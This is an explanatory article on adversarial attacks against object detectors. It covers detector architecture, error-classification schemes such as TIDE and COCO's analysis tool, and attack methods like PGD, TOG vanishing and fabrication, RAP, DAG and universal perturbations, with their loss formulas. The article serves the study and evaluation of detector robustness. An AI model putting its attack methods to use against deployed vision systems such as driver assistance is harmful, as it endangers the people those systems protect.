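# Missed objects, small objects and false detections: how object detectors fail under adversarial attack, and defences aimed at each failure

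## How an object detector works and what an adversarial attack changes

Object detection means finding every object of certain kinds in an image, drawing a rectangular box around each one and giving it a class label such as "car" or "person". Self-driving cars and video surveillance rely on it. An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to the image, often too slight for a person to notice, that makes the detector miss an object, report one where there is only background, attach the wrong label or put the box in the wrong place. In *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, Li, Chen and Hu (2023) attacked three ordinary detectors that had each scored above 60 out of 100 on a standard measure of accuracy, and all three then scored below 2.

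### From image to boxes

An image first passes through the backbone, a general feature-extracting network that developers usually train beforehand on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The backbone turns the image into feature maps, which are coarse grids where each cell holds a list of numbers describing the part of the image around it. In ResNet-50, a common backbone, successive maps have one cell for every 4, 8, 16 and 32 pixels in each direction. The coarser maps carry more information about what is present and less about exactly where it is.

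This is a problem for small objects. An object 32 pixels wide spans eight cells of the finest map but only one of the coarsest. In *Feature Pyramid Networks for Object Detection*, Lin, Dollár and colleagues (2016) enlarged the coarse maps step by step and added them to the finer ones, so that every level combines precise position with information about content. The detector then takes features for large boxes from the coarse levels and features for small boxes from the fine ones. Its candidate boxes covered a larger share of the annotated objects than those of a detector that used a single map, by 8.0 points overall and 12.9 points for small objects.

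The candidate boxes come from another small network. *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) places nine reference boxes of different sizes and shapes, called anchors, at every cell of a feature map, which gives roughly 20,000 anchors for an image of 1000 by 600 pixels. For each anchor, the network computes an objectness score, which estimates whether the box holds any object, and four corrections that shift and stretch the anchor to fit the object. Computing these corrections is called box regression.

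Many of the corrected boxes cover the same object, so the detector applies non-maximum suppression (NMS). NMS keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats this with the best box still left. In Faster R-CNN, about 2,000 boxes remain, and in ordinary use at most the best 300 go to a second network. This network uses the features inside each box to score every class and "background", and corrects the box again. The detector drops boxes whose class score, which now serves as its confidence, is below a threshold. It then applies NMS again within each class and outputs the remaining boxes.

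An object can therefore disappear at several points. A low objectness score removes its candidate before the detector computes any class score, a low class score removes it at the threshold, and NMS can discard a well-placed box in favour of a badly placed one with a higher score.

Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector, first proposes regions and then classifies them. One-stage detectors, such as SSD and the YOLO family, compute classes and boxes at every grid position in a single pass. *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) presented DETR, which uses neither anchors nor NMS. DETR starts from a fixed number of learned vectors, called object queries, and turns each into either one box with a class or "no object". During training, an algorithm pairs every annotated object with exactly one query. This penalises duplicates, so DETR doesn't need NMS to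 remove them. The original DETR did better than Faster R-CNN on large objects and worse on small ones.

Some detectors do not compute a separate objectness score. According to *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), these detectors use the class confidence for the same purpose.

### Overlap, precision and recall

To score a detector, researchers compare its boxes with ground-truth objects, meaning objects that human annotators have marked with a box and a class label. The measure of fit is intersection over union (IoU):

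IoU = area that both boxes share / area that the two boxes jointly cover

Intersection over union (IoU) runs from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for a perfect match. The same error in pixels lowers the IoU of a small box more than that of a large one. If a box of 32×32 pixels shifts sideways by 8 pixels, its IoU with the original position is 0.60. For a box of 128×128 pixels, the same shift gives 0.88.

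A detection counts as correct, a true positive, if it has the right class and its IoU with a ground-truth object reaches a chosen threshold, often 0.5. Only one detection per object can count as correct. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of ground-truth objects that have a correct detection. Lowering the confidence threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision. Average precision (AP) summarises this trade-off for a class. It is the area under the curve of precision against recall, calculated by going through all the detections of that class from most to least confident.

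Suppose a test set contains four dogs and the detector returns five "dog" boxes, ranked by confidence, of which the first, second and fourth are correct. Precision is 1 for the first two dogs found and 3/4 when the detector finds the third. It misses the fourth dog, so the last quarter of the recall range adds nothing. The area under the precision-recall curve is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.69.

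Most of the experiments use COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs with 80 object classes. The copy of COCO's evaluation code in the EasyCV software library samples the curve at 101 levels of recall and repeats the calculation at ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. COCO's main AP score is the mean over these thresholds and all classes, while AP50 uses only the 0.5 threshold. Papers usually multiply both by 100. COCO also reports scores by object size. *Comparative analysis of deep learning image detection algorithms* lists small objects (AP_S) as those with an area below 32×32 pixels, medium objects (AP_M) as those between 32×32 and 96×96, and large objects (AP_L) as those above 96×96. About 41% of the objects in COCO are small.

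### The loss, and an attack as a way of raising it

A detector learns by adjusting its parameters to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far its outputs are from the annotations. Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, split the typical loss into three terms:

L = L_cls + L_obj + L_box

The classification term L_cls is large when the correct class has a low probability. The box term L_box grows with the distance between the predicted and the annotated coordinates. For the objectness term, let o be 1 if a candidate box holds an object and 0 if it does not, and let ô be the detector's score. Then

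L_obj = − Σ [ o · log ô + (1 − o) · log(1 − ô) ]

The classification and box terms sum over only the candidates that match a ground-truth object, while the objectness term sums over every candidate, most of which are background. In this form of the loss, therefore, only the objectness term penalises an invented object. Detectors without a separate objectness term, such as DETR, treat background as one more class in the classification term, which is why Li and colleagues write the loss with two terms.

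Background examples can also dominate the loss because there are so many of them. To prevent this, Ren and colleagues train on a sample of 256 anchors per image, up to half of them positive. Carion and colleagues divide the weight of the "no object" class by ten.

Training lowers L by changing the parameters θ. An attack leaves θ alone and raises L by changing the image x. It adds a perturbation δ, one number for each pixel and colour channel, under the condition that no entry exceeds a limit ε. That limit is the perturbation budget, which papers usually give in steps of 1/255 because ordinary image files store 256 levels of brightness per channel. Written out, the attacker looks for

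max L(x + δ, y; θ), subject to |δ| ≤ ε at every pixel,

where y stands for the annotations. No formula gives the maximum directly, so attackers approach it in small steps. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one update:

δ_new = clip( δ + α · sign( ∇L ), −ε, +ε )

The gradient ∇L indicates for each pixel whether a brighter or a darker value would raise the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, so every pixel moves by the same step α. Clipping brings any value that has left the budget back to its edge. (The name speaks of descent because the procedure amounts to descending the negative of the loss.)

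Li and colleagues ran 20 such steps on COCO with a budget of 4/255, so no pixel changed by more than 4 of 255 brightness levels. Each step was a quarter of the budget, the most damaging of four sizes tested. They raised only the classification term of the loss. AP50 fell from 62.2 to 0.1 for Faster R-CNN, from 60.9 to 1.4 for the one-stage detector FCOS, and from 61.9 to 0.2 for DN-DETR, a faster-training descendant of DETR.

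Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted PGD 100,000 times from random points around the same image and found that the final losses were close together. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone will do significantly better than PGD. Their evidence comes from classifiers of small images, though, and someone attacking a detector can also choose which terms of the loss to raise.

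### What the attacker may change and know

The perturbation described so far is faint and covers the whole image, and the attacker needs access to the digital image before it reaches the detector. A patch attack changes only a small area and usually lets the pixels there take any value. This makes the patch plainly visible but also allows an attacker to print it and place it in the scene. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) describes patches as large, local perturbations and attributes the shift towards them to the wish for more practical attacks. A detector that is robust to one kind of change is not necessarily robust to the other, because the limits on the attacker are different.

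Even whole-image attacks with the same stated budget, ε, may allow different amounts of change. Winter and colleagues found that ε strictly limits how far the final image can differ from the original in one published attack, but limits only the change at each step in another. A third attack, set to ε = 5, produced changes of up to 7.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the complete target detector, including its parameters, and can compute the gradient exactly. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on one or more other detectors and applies it to the target, in the hope that they share weaknesses. Li and colleagues found that perturbations transferred more readily between detectors with the same backbone than between detectors that shared only the later, detection-specific parts. Winter and colleagues found that recent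 attacks transferred poorly to detectors based on transformers, the network type that DETR introduced to detection. White-box attacks are the more demanding test, because a detector that withstands transfer attacks may still fail completely against a white-box one.

### Adversarial training in one formula

The most common defence puts attacked images into training. Mądry and colleagues express it as two nested problems:

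min over θ of the average of [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

The inner problem is the attack, which finds the permitted perturbation of each training image that most increases the current model's loss. The outer problem is ordinary training on these attacked images. For a detector, L is the detection loss. The method takes a lot of computation because, in its basic form, each PGD step adds a forward and backward pass through the network to every parameter update.

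If the inner maximum were computed exactly and the resulting loss were close to zero, no attack within the budget could succeed. In practice, PGD only approximates the maximum, and the loss stays well above zero. On CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained classifier classified 46% of images correctly under their strongest white-box attack and 64% under transfer attacks.

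### Many objects, several ways to fail

The 46% figure is easy to interpret because a classifier gives each image one label, which is either right or wrong. Attacks on detectors are harder to score because a COCO image contains seven annotated objects on average and as many as 63. Under attack, the detector may miss some of them, mislabel others, misplace the boxes of a few more and report objects in empty background, all in the same image. Researchers have therefore defined success in different ways. Nguyen and colleagues cite a vanishing attack, which aims to make the detector miss objects, that counts as successful only if it suppresses every box in the image. Winter and colleagues describe a mislabelling attack that counts as successful if one chosen object receives the intended wrong label.

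AP avoids these differences of definition, but it merges the errors into one number. In the example of the four dogs, AP was 0.69. If an attack hides the dog detected with the highest confidence, AP drops to about 0.42. If the attack instead leaves all the detected dogs in place and adds one false box at the top of the ranking, AP drops to about 0.48. The two scores are close, but the first error would make a driver-assistance system fail to brake, while the second might make it brake for nothing.

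## How detection errors are classified

Average precision (AP) merges all of a detector's errors into one number, so researchers also sort the errors by type. COCO's analysis tool and a later toolbox called TIDE do this by comparing each box the detector outputs with the annotations. Another method identifies the component inside the detector that lost the object, while papers on attacks usually classify errors by the result the attacker wants. The same failure can have different names in these schemes, and the names do not match one to one.

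### Relaxing the rules in sequence

COCO's tool adapts a method for sorting false positives that Derek Hoiem and colleagues published in 2012. It begins with a strict scoring rule, relaxes it one step at a time and draws a new precision-recall curve after each step. The area between two neighbouring curves is the amount of AP that the tool attributes to the error it has just forgiven. There are seven settings:

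- C75: a box is correct only if its IoU with an object of the same class is at least 0.75.
- C50: the required IoU drops to 0.5.
- Loc: it drops to 0.1, so badly placed boxes now count as correct.
- Sim: the tool ignores false positives that lie on an object of a similar class.
- Oth: it ignores false positives on objects of any other class.
- BG: it removes all remaining false positives, most of them on background.
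- FN: it also forgives the objects that are still unfound, which brings AP to 1 by definition.

Two classes are "similar" if they belong to the same supercategory, as cars and trucks both belong to "vehicle". *coco error analysis*, a Python version of the tool, calls mix-ups between similar classes "superclass confusion".

The result is detailed but hard to read. According to the comments in EasyCV's copy of the code, the tool draws a plot for each of the 80 classes, each of the 12 supercategories and the whole dataset, at each of four ranges of object size. That makes 372 plots with seven curves each. The Sim step also requires supercategories, which many other datasets lack.

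### TIDE's six types

*TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020) reduced the analysis to one number per type of error. It needs only the detector's output file and the annotations. A box is well placed if its IoU with an object is at least 0.5, and on background if its IoU with every object is below 0.1. TIDE then assigns every false positive and false negative to one of six types.

| Type | What happened | Best overlap with an annotated object | How TIDE corrects it |
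|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Good box, wrong class | At least 0.5, object of another class | Changes the class |
| Localisation | Right class, poor box | 0.1 to 0.5, object of the same class | Moves the box onto the object |
| Both | Wrong class and poor box | 0.1 to 0.5, object of another class | Deletes the box |
| Duplicate | Extra box on an object already found | At least 0.5, object of the same class | Deletes the box |
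| Background | Box where nothing is annotated | Below 0.1 for every object | Deletes the box |
| Missed | False negative that no classification or localisation error explains | None that qualifies | Removes the object from the total |

TIDE defines a missed object narrowly. If a detector labels a car as a truck, the car is a false negative, but TIDE records a classification error, not a missed object. If a box is both misplaced and mislabelled, however, TIDE deletes the box and still counts the object underneath as missed, unless another box accounts for it.

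To weigh a type, TIDE corrects all errors of that type, leaves the others in place and recalculates the score:

ΔAP = AP after the correction − original AP

Bolya and colleagues applied this method to Mask R-CNN, an extension of Faster R-CNN that also outlines each object. Its AP50 on unattacked COCO images was 61.7. Correcting missed objects would have added 7.0 points, localisation errors 6.2, background errors 4.1, classification errors 3.3, combined errors 1.2 and duplicates 0.2.

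Two other measures divide the errors more coarsely. One deletes every false positive, and the other removes every false negative from the total, whatever its cause. For Mask R-CNN, the false-negative measure was 15.3 points, more than twice the 7.0 for missed objects. Papers may therefore report very different numbers for the same detector, depending on whether they measure missed objects or false negatives.

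By convention, TIDE corrects for missed objects by removing them from the total, which amounts to assuming that the detector would have been as precise on them as on the objects it found. The alternative, adding a correct box for each missed object, would require an arbitrary confidence score. Bolya and colleagues tried several. A score of 1 put the new boxes at the top of the ranking and made missed objects look too important. A very low score made them look almost irrelevant for detectors that fill COCO's allowance of 100 boxes per image with low-confidence boxes.

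The IoU threshold matters even more. When Bolya and colleagues raised it from 0.5 to 0.9, Mask R-CNN's AP fell to 12.0 and the localisation error grew from 6.2 to 55.1 points, while the background error shrank to 0.3. COCO's main AP score includes these stricter thresholds, so it penalises misplaced boxes far more than AP50 does. The choice of metric alone can therefore make an attack that shifts boxes slightly look harmless in one paper and severe in another.

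Some apparent detection errors come from problems in the annotations. Bolya and colleagues examined Mask R-CNN's 100 most confident background errors and found that 57 involved a wrong or ambiguous annotation, such as an unlabelled doughnut. Among 100 randomly chosen missed objects, only 11 involved such an annotation. Attack tests should therefore also report the errors on clean images, since many boxes counted as false were there before the attack.

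### Why the order of correction changes the shares

COCO's tool keeps earlier corrections in place as it applies new ones, while TIDE applies each correction separately to the detector's original output.

Suppose a test set contains four sheep and the detector returns four "sheep" boxes. In order of decreasing confidence, the first and third boxes are on background, and the second and fourth correctly detect two of the sheep. The detector misses the other two. Precision is 1/2 at both correct boxes and recall reaches 1/2, so AP is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

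Deleting the two background boxes raises AP from 0.25 to 0.5, and then removing the two missed sheep from the total raises it to 1. In this order, background errors account for 0.25 of the lost AP and missed sheep for 0.5. Reversing the order swaps these values, so the error corrected last always accounts for twice as much, even though the detector's output is the same. TIDE corrects each error type separately, starting from the original output, and assigns 0.25 to each.

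Bolya and colleagues write the sequential gain from correcting error a after error b as

ΔAP(a | b) = AP with a and b corrected − AP with only b corrected

and give two reasons why it usually exceeds the gain from correcting a alone. False positives are in the denominator of precision, so deleting one has a larger effect when few others remain. Finding more objects also lengthens the part of the recall range that has any precision at all, so each later gain in precision covers more area. On Mask R-CNN's real output, they swapped the background and classification steps of the COCO analysis, and the share of background errors shrank considerably.

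They also argue that sequential gains do not reflect how developers work, because nobody removes all localisation errors before starting on the next type. The drawback of correcting each type separately is that the starting score and the gains do not add up to 100. Mask R-CNN's 61.7 points and the six gains total 83.7, and the remaining 16.3 points appear only when several types are corrected together.

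When a detector is under heavy attack, the gains from fixing each error type separately can leave most of the lost AP unexplained. Suppose there are 20 sheep, and the detector finds one but ranks nine false boxes above it. AP is 1/10 × 1/20 = 0.005. Deleting only the false boxes raises it to 0.05, and removing only the missed sheep from the ground truth raises it to 0.1, but doing both raises it to 1. The two separate gains add up to 0.14, while the detector lost 0.995. TIDE can still show which error type has the larger effect in such a case, but small values do not mean that the errors are minor.

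Borji (2020), in *Empirical Upper Bound, Error Diagnosis and Invariance Analysis of Modern Object Detectors*, also corrected errors in sequence, and concluded that confusion with the background and with other classes lowers a detector's score the most. Removing the boxes with these errors raised Mask R-CNN's score on COCO from 42.1 to 70.1. Correcting misplaced boxes then added 8.9 points, removing duplicates 3.7 and adding the missed objects 17.3. Bolya and colleagues attribute the prominence of background errors to the sequential procedure, but that explanation fits poorly with Borji's order, because correcting these errors first should understate their effect.

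The definitions explain this better. Borji examines each class separately, so a "truck" box on a car overlaps no truck and falls into the same group as a "truck" box on empty road. Part of the first jump may also come from a more lenient IoU threshold, because the starting score of 42.1 is an average over all thresholds, while the diagnosis uses 0.5.

### Where the detector loses an object

TIDE shows that an object has no correct box, but not which component of the detector failed. *What's in the Black Box?* (Miller, Moghadam and colleagues, 2022) traces false negatives back through Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet, an anchor-based one-stage detector, and distinguishes five mechanisms behind them.

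In a proposal process failure, no candidate box has an overlap of at least 0.5 with the object. Either the proposal network never placed a box there, or it gave the box an objectness score too low for it to be kept as a candidate. The later components therefore receive no suitable box for the object.

In a regressor failure, at least one candidate covers the object well enough before the second round of corrections, but none does afterwards.

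In a background classification failure, the detector places a box well around the object but treats the object as background, because the classifier scores every object class in the box below the confidence threshold. Miller and colleagues set this threshold at 0.3.

An interclass classification error occurs when a well-placed box scores below the threshold for the right class and above it for a wrong one.

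In the last mechanism, classifier calibration, non-maximum suppression (NMS) deletes a well-placed box with the right class and a sufficient score because a badly placed box nearby has a higher score. For example, if a box with an IoU of 0.6 has a confidence of 0.7, and a box with an IoU of 0.4 has a confidence of 0.9, NMS keeps only the worse one when the two overlap enough. Miller and colleagues attribute this error to the classifier, because it should have scored the better box higher.

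Their algorithm checks these cases backwards from the end of the process. It first looks for a well-placed box among the corrected ones. If it finds one, it uses the class scores to distinguish between calibration, interclass and background failures. Otherwise, it checks whether any of the original candidates was well placed, which separates regressor failures from proposal failures.

On unattacked COCO images, Faster R-CNN failed to detect 28.8% of the objects and RetinaNet 32.7%. The mechanisms behind these false negatives were as follows, in per cent:

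| Mechanism | Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal process | 20.0 | 5.9 |
| Regressor | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| Background classification | 58.2 | 77.9 |
| Interclass classification | 12.2 | 9.5 |
| Classifier calibration | 7.1 | 6.6 |

Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet differ in proposal failures because of their designs. For a 640 by 480 pixel image, Faster R-CNN passes 1,000 proposals to its classifier, whereas RetinaNet classifies all 163,206 anchors. RetinaNet therefore rarely lacks a suitable box, but its classifier has to reject far more background and rejects more real objects in the process.

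TIDE's category names do not always identify the cause of an error. Miller and colleagues found that the classifier caused most of the false negatives that TIDE counts as localisation errors, because it either rejected the well-placed boxes or ranked them too low. Better box regression would not have helped. TIDE's missed objects, about half of all false negatives in both detectors, include both proposal failures and background classification failures, which look identical in the output.

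The share of failures caused by each mechanism also changes with the images. When a robot filmed household objects from unusual angles, interclass confusion became the main mechanism. In footage from an underground robotics competition, background classification caused 82.8% of Faster R-CNN's false negatives and 94.6% of RetinaNet's. *Why Object Detectors Fail* (Miller, Goode and colleagues) found a larger share of background classification failures for camouflaged animals than in its other datasets. If lighting, viewpoint and camouflage can change the pattern this much, the pattern on clean images is a poor guide to the errors an attack will cause.

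The method has two limits that matter for attacks. It covers only detectors with anchor boxes. A detector such as DETR has no NMS step, so it cannot have a calibration failure as the method defines it. The method also leaves out the backbone, because the backbone does not itself locate or classify objects. If an attack distorts the backbone's features, the algorithm will still attribute the error to the classifier. Li and colleagues found that perturbations transfer most readily between detectors with the same backbone, so the component where the failure appears may not be the one that needs protection.

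### What the attacker wants to achieve

Attack papers usually start from the intended result. Winter and colleagues sort published attacks by outcome:

- A vanishing attack is meant to remove one or more objects from the detector's output. Many papers on patches call it a hiding attack.
- A fabrication attack is meant to produce boxes for objects that do not exist. Some of these attacks also try to keep the real detections intact.
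- A mislabelling attack is meant to change an object's class, either to one the attacker has chosen or to any wrong one.
- A random-output attack has no particular error as its aim. Some objects may disappear, others may change class and new ones may appear.
- A latency attack is meant to slow the detector down, for example by flooding NMS with candidate boxes.

A few attacks fit none of these groups. ShiftAttack, for instance, moves the predicted boxes away from the objects. Some methods fit several groups. TOG, a family of attacks, has separate settings for vanishing, fabrication, mislabelling and random output. Phantom Sponges is both a fabrication attack and a latency attack, because the objects it adds slow NMS down.

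These categories describe an attack's aim, and the errors it causes may be of another kind. If a patch makes a detector label a pedestrian as a dog, the attack on the "person" class has succeeded as measured by that class's AP, even though the detector still draws a box around the pedestrian. TIDE would report a classification error, not a missed object. The distinction matters for a car that brakes for anything in its path.

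Attack success rates do not solve the problem, because the rules behind them differ, including in how much overlap they require. Winter and colleagues cite a mislabelling attack that requires an IoU above 0.3 between the mislabelled box and the object. They also cite a vanishing attack for which a detection counts as intact only if its IoU is above 0.5 and its confidence is above a threshold that varies by detector.

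### Two scores for attacked detectors

Winter and colleagues propose two measures to use alongside AP in every test, whatever the attack's aim. For the first, AP_loc, they merge all the classes into one before calculating AP, so a box labelled "truck" around a car counts as correct if it fits the car well enough. AP_loc measures whether the detector finds objects, and it falls when an attack hides objects or adds false ones. Merging the classes also gives a common class such as "person" more influence than it has on ordinary AP, where every class counts equally, so the gap between AP and AP_loc only roughly indicates how many labels are wrong.

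The classification success ratio (CSR) is meant to measure the labels:

CSR = number of objects found with the correct class / number of all annotated objects

For each object, Winter and colleagues take the most confident box with a sufficient IoU and check its class. They describe the resulting measure, CSR, as equivalent to recall over all classes together, but the two can differ when an object has two boxes. If a car has a "truck" box with a confidence of 0.9 and a "car" box with 0.8, the car counts as found under ordinary recall but as a failure under CSR, because only the truck box is checked.

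A more serious problem is that CSR falls when a detector fails to locate an object, although Winter and colleagues say it measures classification independently of such failures. This happens because the denominator includes every object. If an attack hides one of three objects and leaves the other two correctly labelled, CSR falls from 1 to 2/3, even though no label has changed. Dividing by the number of objects with a well-placed box would keep the ratio at 1. A fall in CSR points to mislabelling only if AP_loc has fallen much less.

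### One image under every scheme

An example street scene has three annotated objects: a car, a person and a 16×16-pixel traffic light. The detector returns three boxes. The first labels the car as a truck, with an IoU of 0.8. The second labels the person correctly, but with an IoU of only 0.3. The third labels an empty part of the sky as a bird. The traffic light has no box.

None of the three objects has a box with the right class and an IoU of at least 0.5, so all three objects are false negatives and all three boxes are false positives. But TIDE counts only one missed object.

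| Error | TIDE type | Step at which COCO's tool forgives it | Corresponding attack outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car labelled as truck | Classification | Sim for the truck box, FN for the car | Mislabelling |
| Person with an IoU of 0.3 | Localisation | Loc | Shifted box |
| Traffic light without a box | Missed | FN | Vanishing |
| Bird in empty sky | Background | BG | Fabrication |

The two output-based schemes treat the car differently. COCO's tool evaluates each class separately, so although the Sim step stops penalising the truck box, the car has no matching "car" box and stays unmatched until the last step, FN. TIDE changes the box's label, which both removes the false truck and matches the box to the car. The same image therefore contributes two objects to COCO's FN step and one to TIDE's missed objects.

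The table omits Miller and colleagues' mechanisms because different mechanisms can produce the same output. The car is probably an interclass failure. The detector might have generated no proposal for the traffic light, or the classifier might have rejected a good one. NMS might have deleted a better box for the person.

The two scores by Winter and colleagues also differ. CSR is 0 out of 3, although only one object has a wrong label. For AP_loc at an IoU of 0.5, the truck box is correct and the other two are false. AP_loc is 1/3 if the truck box has the highest confidence and 1/9 if it has the lowest.

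An object's size also affects how an error is classified. If the detector had drawn a box for the traffic light but placed it 14 pixels too far to one side, the IoU would be 0.07, which is below TIDE's lower threshold. The box would count as a background error, and the traffic light would still count as missed. A large object would still count as found after the same shift. Some of the missed small objects and false boxes that TIDE reports may therefore be small errors of position.

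### False positives that leave AP unchanged

The position of a false positive in the ranking determines its cost. With the detections ordered by confidence, AP is, apart from smoothing of the curve, the sum

AP = Σ (R_k − R_(k−1)) · P_k

where P_k and R_k are precision and recall over the first k detections. A false positive finds no object, so recall does not rise at its rank and its own term is zero. It affects AP only by lowering the precision of correct detections further down. If there are none, AP stays exactly the same.

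An attack can add many false boxes without changing AP if they all rank below the weakest correct box. In the earlier example with four dogs, the first, second and fourth of five boxes were correct, and AP was 0.69. If an attack adds 50 false boxes below the fifth, AP is still 0.69, but the share of correct boxes drops from 3 in 5 to 3 in 55. Suppose the weakest correct box has a confidence of 0.6, the new boxes have 0.5, and the system acts on every box above 0.3. It would then react to 50 dogs that do not exist.

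In a large test set, the effect is seldom this complete. The ranking covers all images, and the weakest correct detection of a common class usually has very low confidence, so few false boxes can rank below it. False boxes of middling confidence therefore lower AP, but only slightly. Borji's experiments on unattacked objects suggest how little extra boxes can affect AP. He placed each of COCO's 36,781 test objects alone on a white background and counted the boxes each detector produced. Faster R-CNN produced 209,094 and reached an AP of 31.1. FCOS produced 1,302,592, about 35 per object, and reached a higher AP of 34.5.

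A detector's score can improve even when it produces more false positives. COCO's rules limit the number of detections per image, and *Evaluating Large-Vocabulary Object Detectors* (2021) describes a way to exploit this limit. Reporting fewer boxes for frequent classes and more for rare ones raised AP substantially, even though it removed some confident, correct detections and added less confident false ones.

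One way to expose false positives is to test on images without any target objects. *From COCO to COCO-FP* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) added 3,772 ordinary photographs without any COCO objects to COCO's 5,000 validation images. The new images cannot produce a correct detection, so any drop in AP comes from false boxes that rank above correct ones. AP50 fell by 7.1 points, from 72.8 to 65.7, for YOLOv9-E, a recent one-stage detector, but by only 2.8 points for DINO, a descendant of DETR. The test still does not measure false boxes ranked below every correct one.

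TIDE's background error also leaves out false boxes that rank below every correct detection, because deleting them does not change AP. AP_loc leaves them out too, and CSR does not count any boxes on empty background. Papers on fabrication attacks therefore often report the share of all detections that are false. This share includes low-ranked boxes, but it depends on the confidence threshold, so a comparison between two detectors is fair only if the paper states the threshold for both.

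## How attacks hide objects and create false ones

A detector outputs a box only if the box's confidence passes a threshold and non-maximum suppression (NMS) doesn't remove it in favour of a higher-scoring box nearby. The simplest attacks change the scores, so that boxes on real objects fall below the threshold or boxes on background rise above it. Others interfere with NMS or distort the backbone's features, which the detector uses to compute both scores and positions.

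### Lowering and raising objectness

*TOG* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced Targeted adversarial Objectness Gradient attacks, which adjust an image until the detector's output matches a false result that the attacker has chosen. In a vanishing attack, the attacker chooses a result with no objects.

With no objects to match, the box and classification terms of the loss have nothing to sum over. Only the objectness term remains, and because o is 0 for every candidate, it shrinks to

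L_obj(x′, ∅) = − Σ log(1 − ô)

Here x′ is the attacked image, ∅ stands for the empty list of objects, and the sum runs over all candidate boxes. The loss is close to zero if every objectness score ô is close to 0, and it becomes very large if any score approaches 1. Three months later, Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens*, used this loss both to hide objects and to invent them. Only the sign of the step differs:

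| | Vanishing | Fabrication |
|---|---|---|
| Step | x′ − α · sign( ∇L_obj(x′, ∅) ) | x′ + α · sign( ∇L_obj(x′, ∅) ) |
| Effect on objectness scores | Lowers them | Raises them |
| Resulting error | False negatives | Background false positives |

After each step, the attack clips the image back to the perturbation budget.

In YOLOv3, a one-stage detector, the confidence of a box is its objectness multiplied by its highest class probability. If a car has an objectness of 0.9 and a "car" probability of 0.9, its confidence is 0.81. An attack that lowers the objectness to 0.2 brings the confidence down to 0.18, below a common threshold of 0.25, even though the class probability is unchanged.

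Hiding objects and inventing them are difficult in different ways. The detector computes ô from a raw score that can take any value, and the gradient of the loss with respect to that raw score is ô. A vanishing step therefore has the most effect on the boxes that the detector is most likely to output. A fabrication step has little effect at first on background candidates whose scores are close to 0, but its effect grows as those scores rise. On the other hand, a vanishing attack has to lower the score of every good candidate on an object, because NMS would otherwise keep the next best one, while a fabrication attack needs only one candidate to pass.

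The name "TOG fabrication" covers two different attacks. In their first report, Chow and colleagues took the detector's output on the clean image as the reference and increased the whole loss relative to it. This raises objectness on background, but it also lowers objectness on the real objects and disturbs their boxes and labels. In their later paper, they call this update an untargeted attack and use "fabrication" only for the version in the table, which raises all scores, including those of real objects. A result for TOG fabrication may therefore reflect only added boxes or both added and lost boxes, depending on which definition the experiment used.

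TOG's mislabelling attack aims to change the labels of detected objects while keeping their bounding boxes the same. For each object, the attacker can target either the class to which the detector gives the lowest probability or the one to which it gives the second highest.

### Attacks on region proposals

Some attacks that preceded TOG depend on the region proposal network of two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN. Robust Adversarial Perturbation (RAP, 2018) acts on the proposals themselves. In the notation of Chow and colleagues, it minimises

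Σ [ log ô + (b̂ − τ)² ]

over the proposals that the network considers foreground, where b̂ stands for the proposed box coordinates and τ for large offsets. The logarithm lowers the objectness of these proposals, so an object can lose its candidates before the classifier examines them. In the scheme of Miller and colleagues, this is a proposal process failure. The squared term displaces whatever proposals survive, so the second stage receives poor boxes even when it receives any.

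Dense Adversary Generation (DAG, 2017) also needs the proposals but attacks the classifier. It first raises the overlap threshold of the proposal network's NMS to 0.9, which keeps nearly all proposals available to attack. It then gives each proposal a random wrong label and lowers the probability of the correct class relative to that of the wrong one.

*Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors* (2019) explains why an attack targets so many proposals. If a perturbation affects only some of an object's candidate boxes, the detector may select a different set at the next step and still recognise the object. The camouflage attack therefore also extracts proposals densely. It acts on both outputs of the second stage by lowering the confidence of the true class or raising that of a chosen class, while also shifting the boxes and changing their proportions.

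RAP and DAG cannot directly attack one-stage detectors, which have no proposal network. *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Image and Video Object Detection* (2018) introduced UEA, an attack that avoids this limitation. It trains a generator network to produce perturbations that change class predictions and corrupt the backbone's feature maps. SSD, a one-stage detector, also relies on such feature maps, so images generated using Faster R-CNN could fool it too. Once trained, the generator needs no new optimisation for each image, which makes it practical for video.

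TOG removed the need for a proposal network, because the attack can use the gradient of any detector's training loss. Later attacks on the backbone developed UEA's other idea, that detectors of different designs learn similar features.

### One perturbation for every image

The attacks described so far compute a new perturbation for each image. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that the attacker computes once and can add to any image. To create one for TOG's universal vanishing attack, Chow and colleagues went through 12,800 training images. For each image, they calculated the additional change that would push the detector towards an empty output, added it to the pattern and clipped the result to the perturbation budget. They repeated this pass up to 50 times.

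Creating the universal pattern took 8 hours for a YOLOv3 detector with a small backbone. Applying it took 0.0014 seconds per image, compared with 0.37 seconds for computing a vanishing attack from scratch, so the universal attack is fast enough for a video stream. However, it is weaker than the image-specific attack. On VOC, an older dataset with 20 classes, it reduced the detector's AP from 72.5 to 20.4, while the image-specific attack reduced it to 0.6.

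The universal attack behind these figures is white-box in terms of what the attacker knows, because Chow and colleagues computed its pattern with the parameters of the same detector they then attacked. They describe it as black-box because applying the pattern requires no access to the detector.

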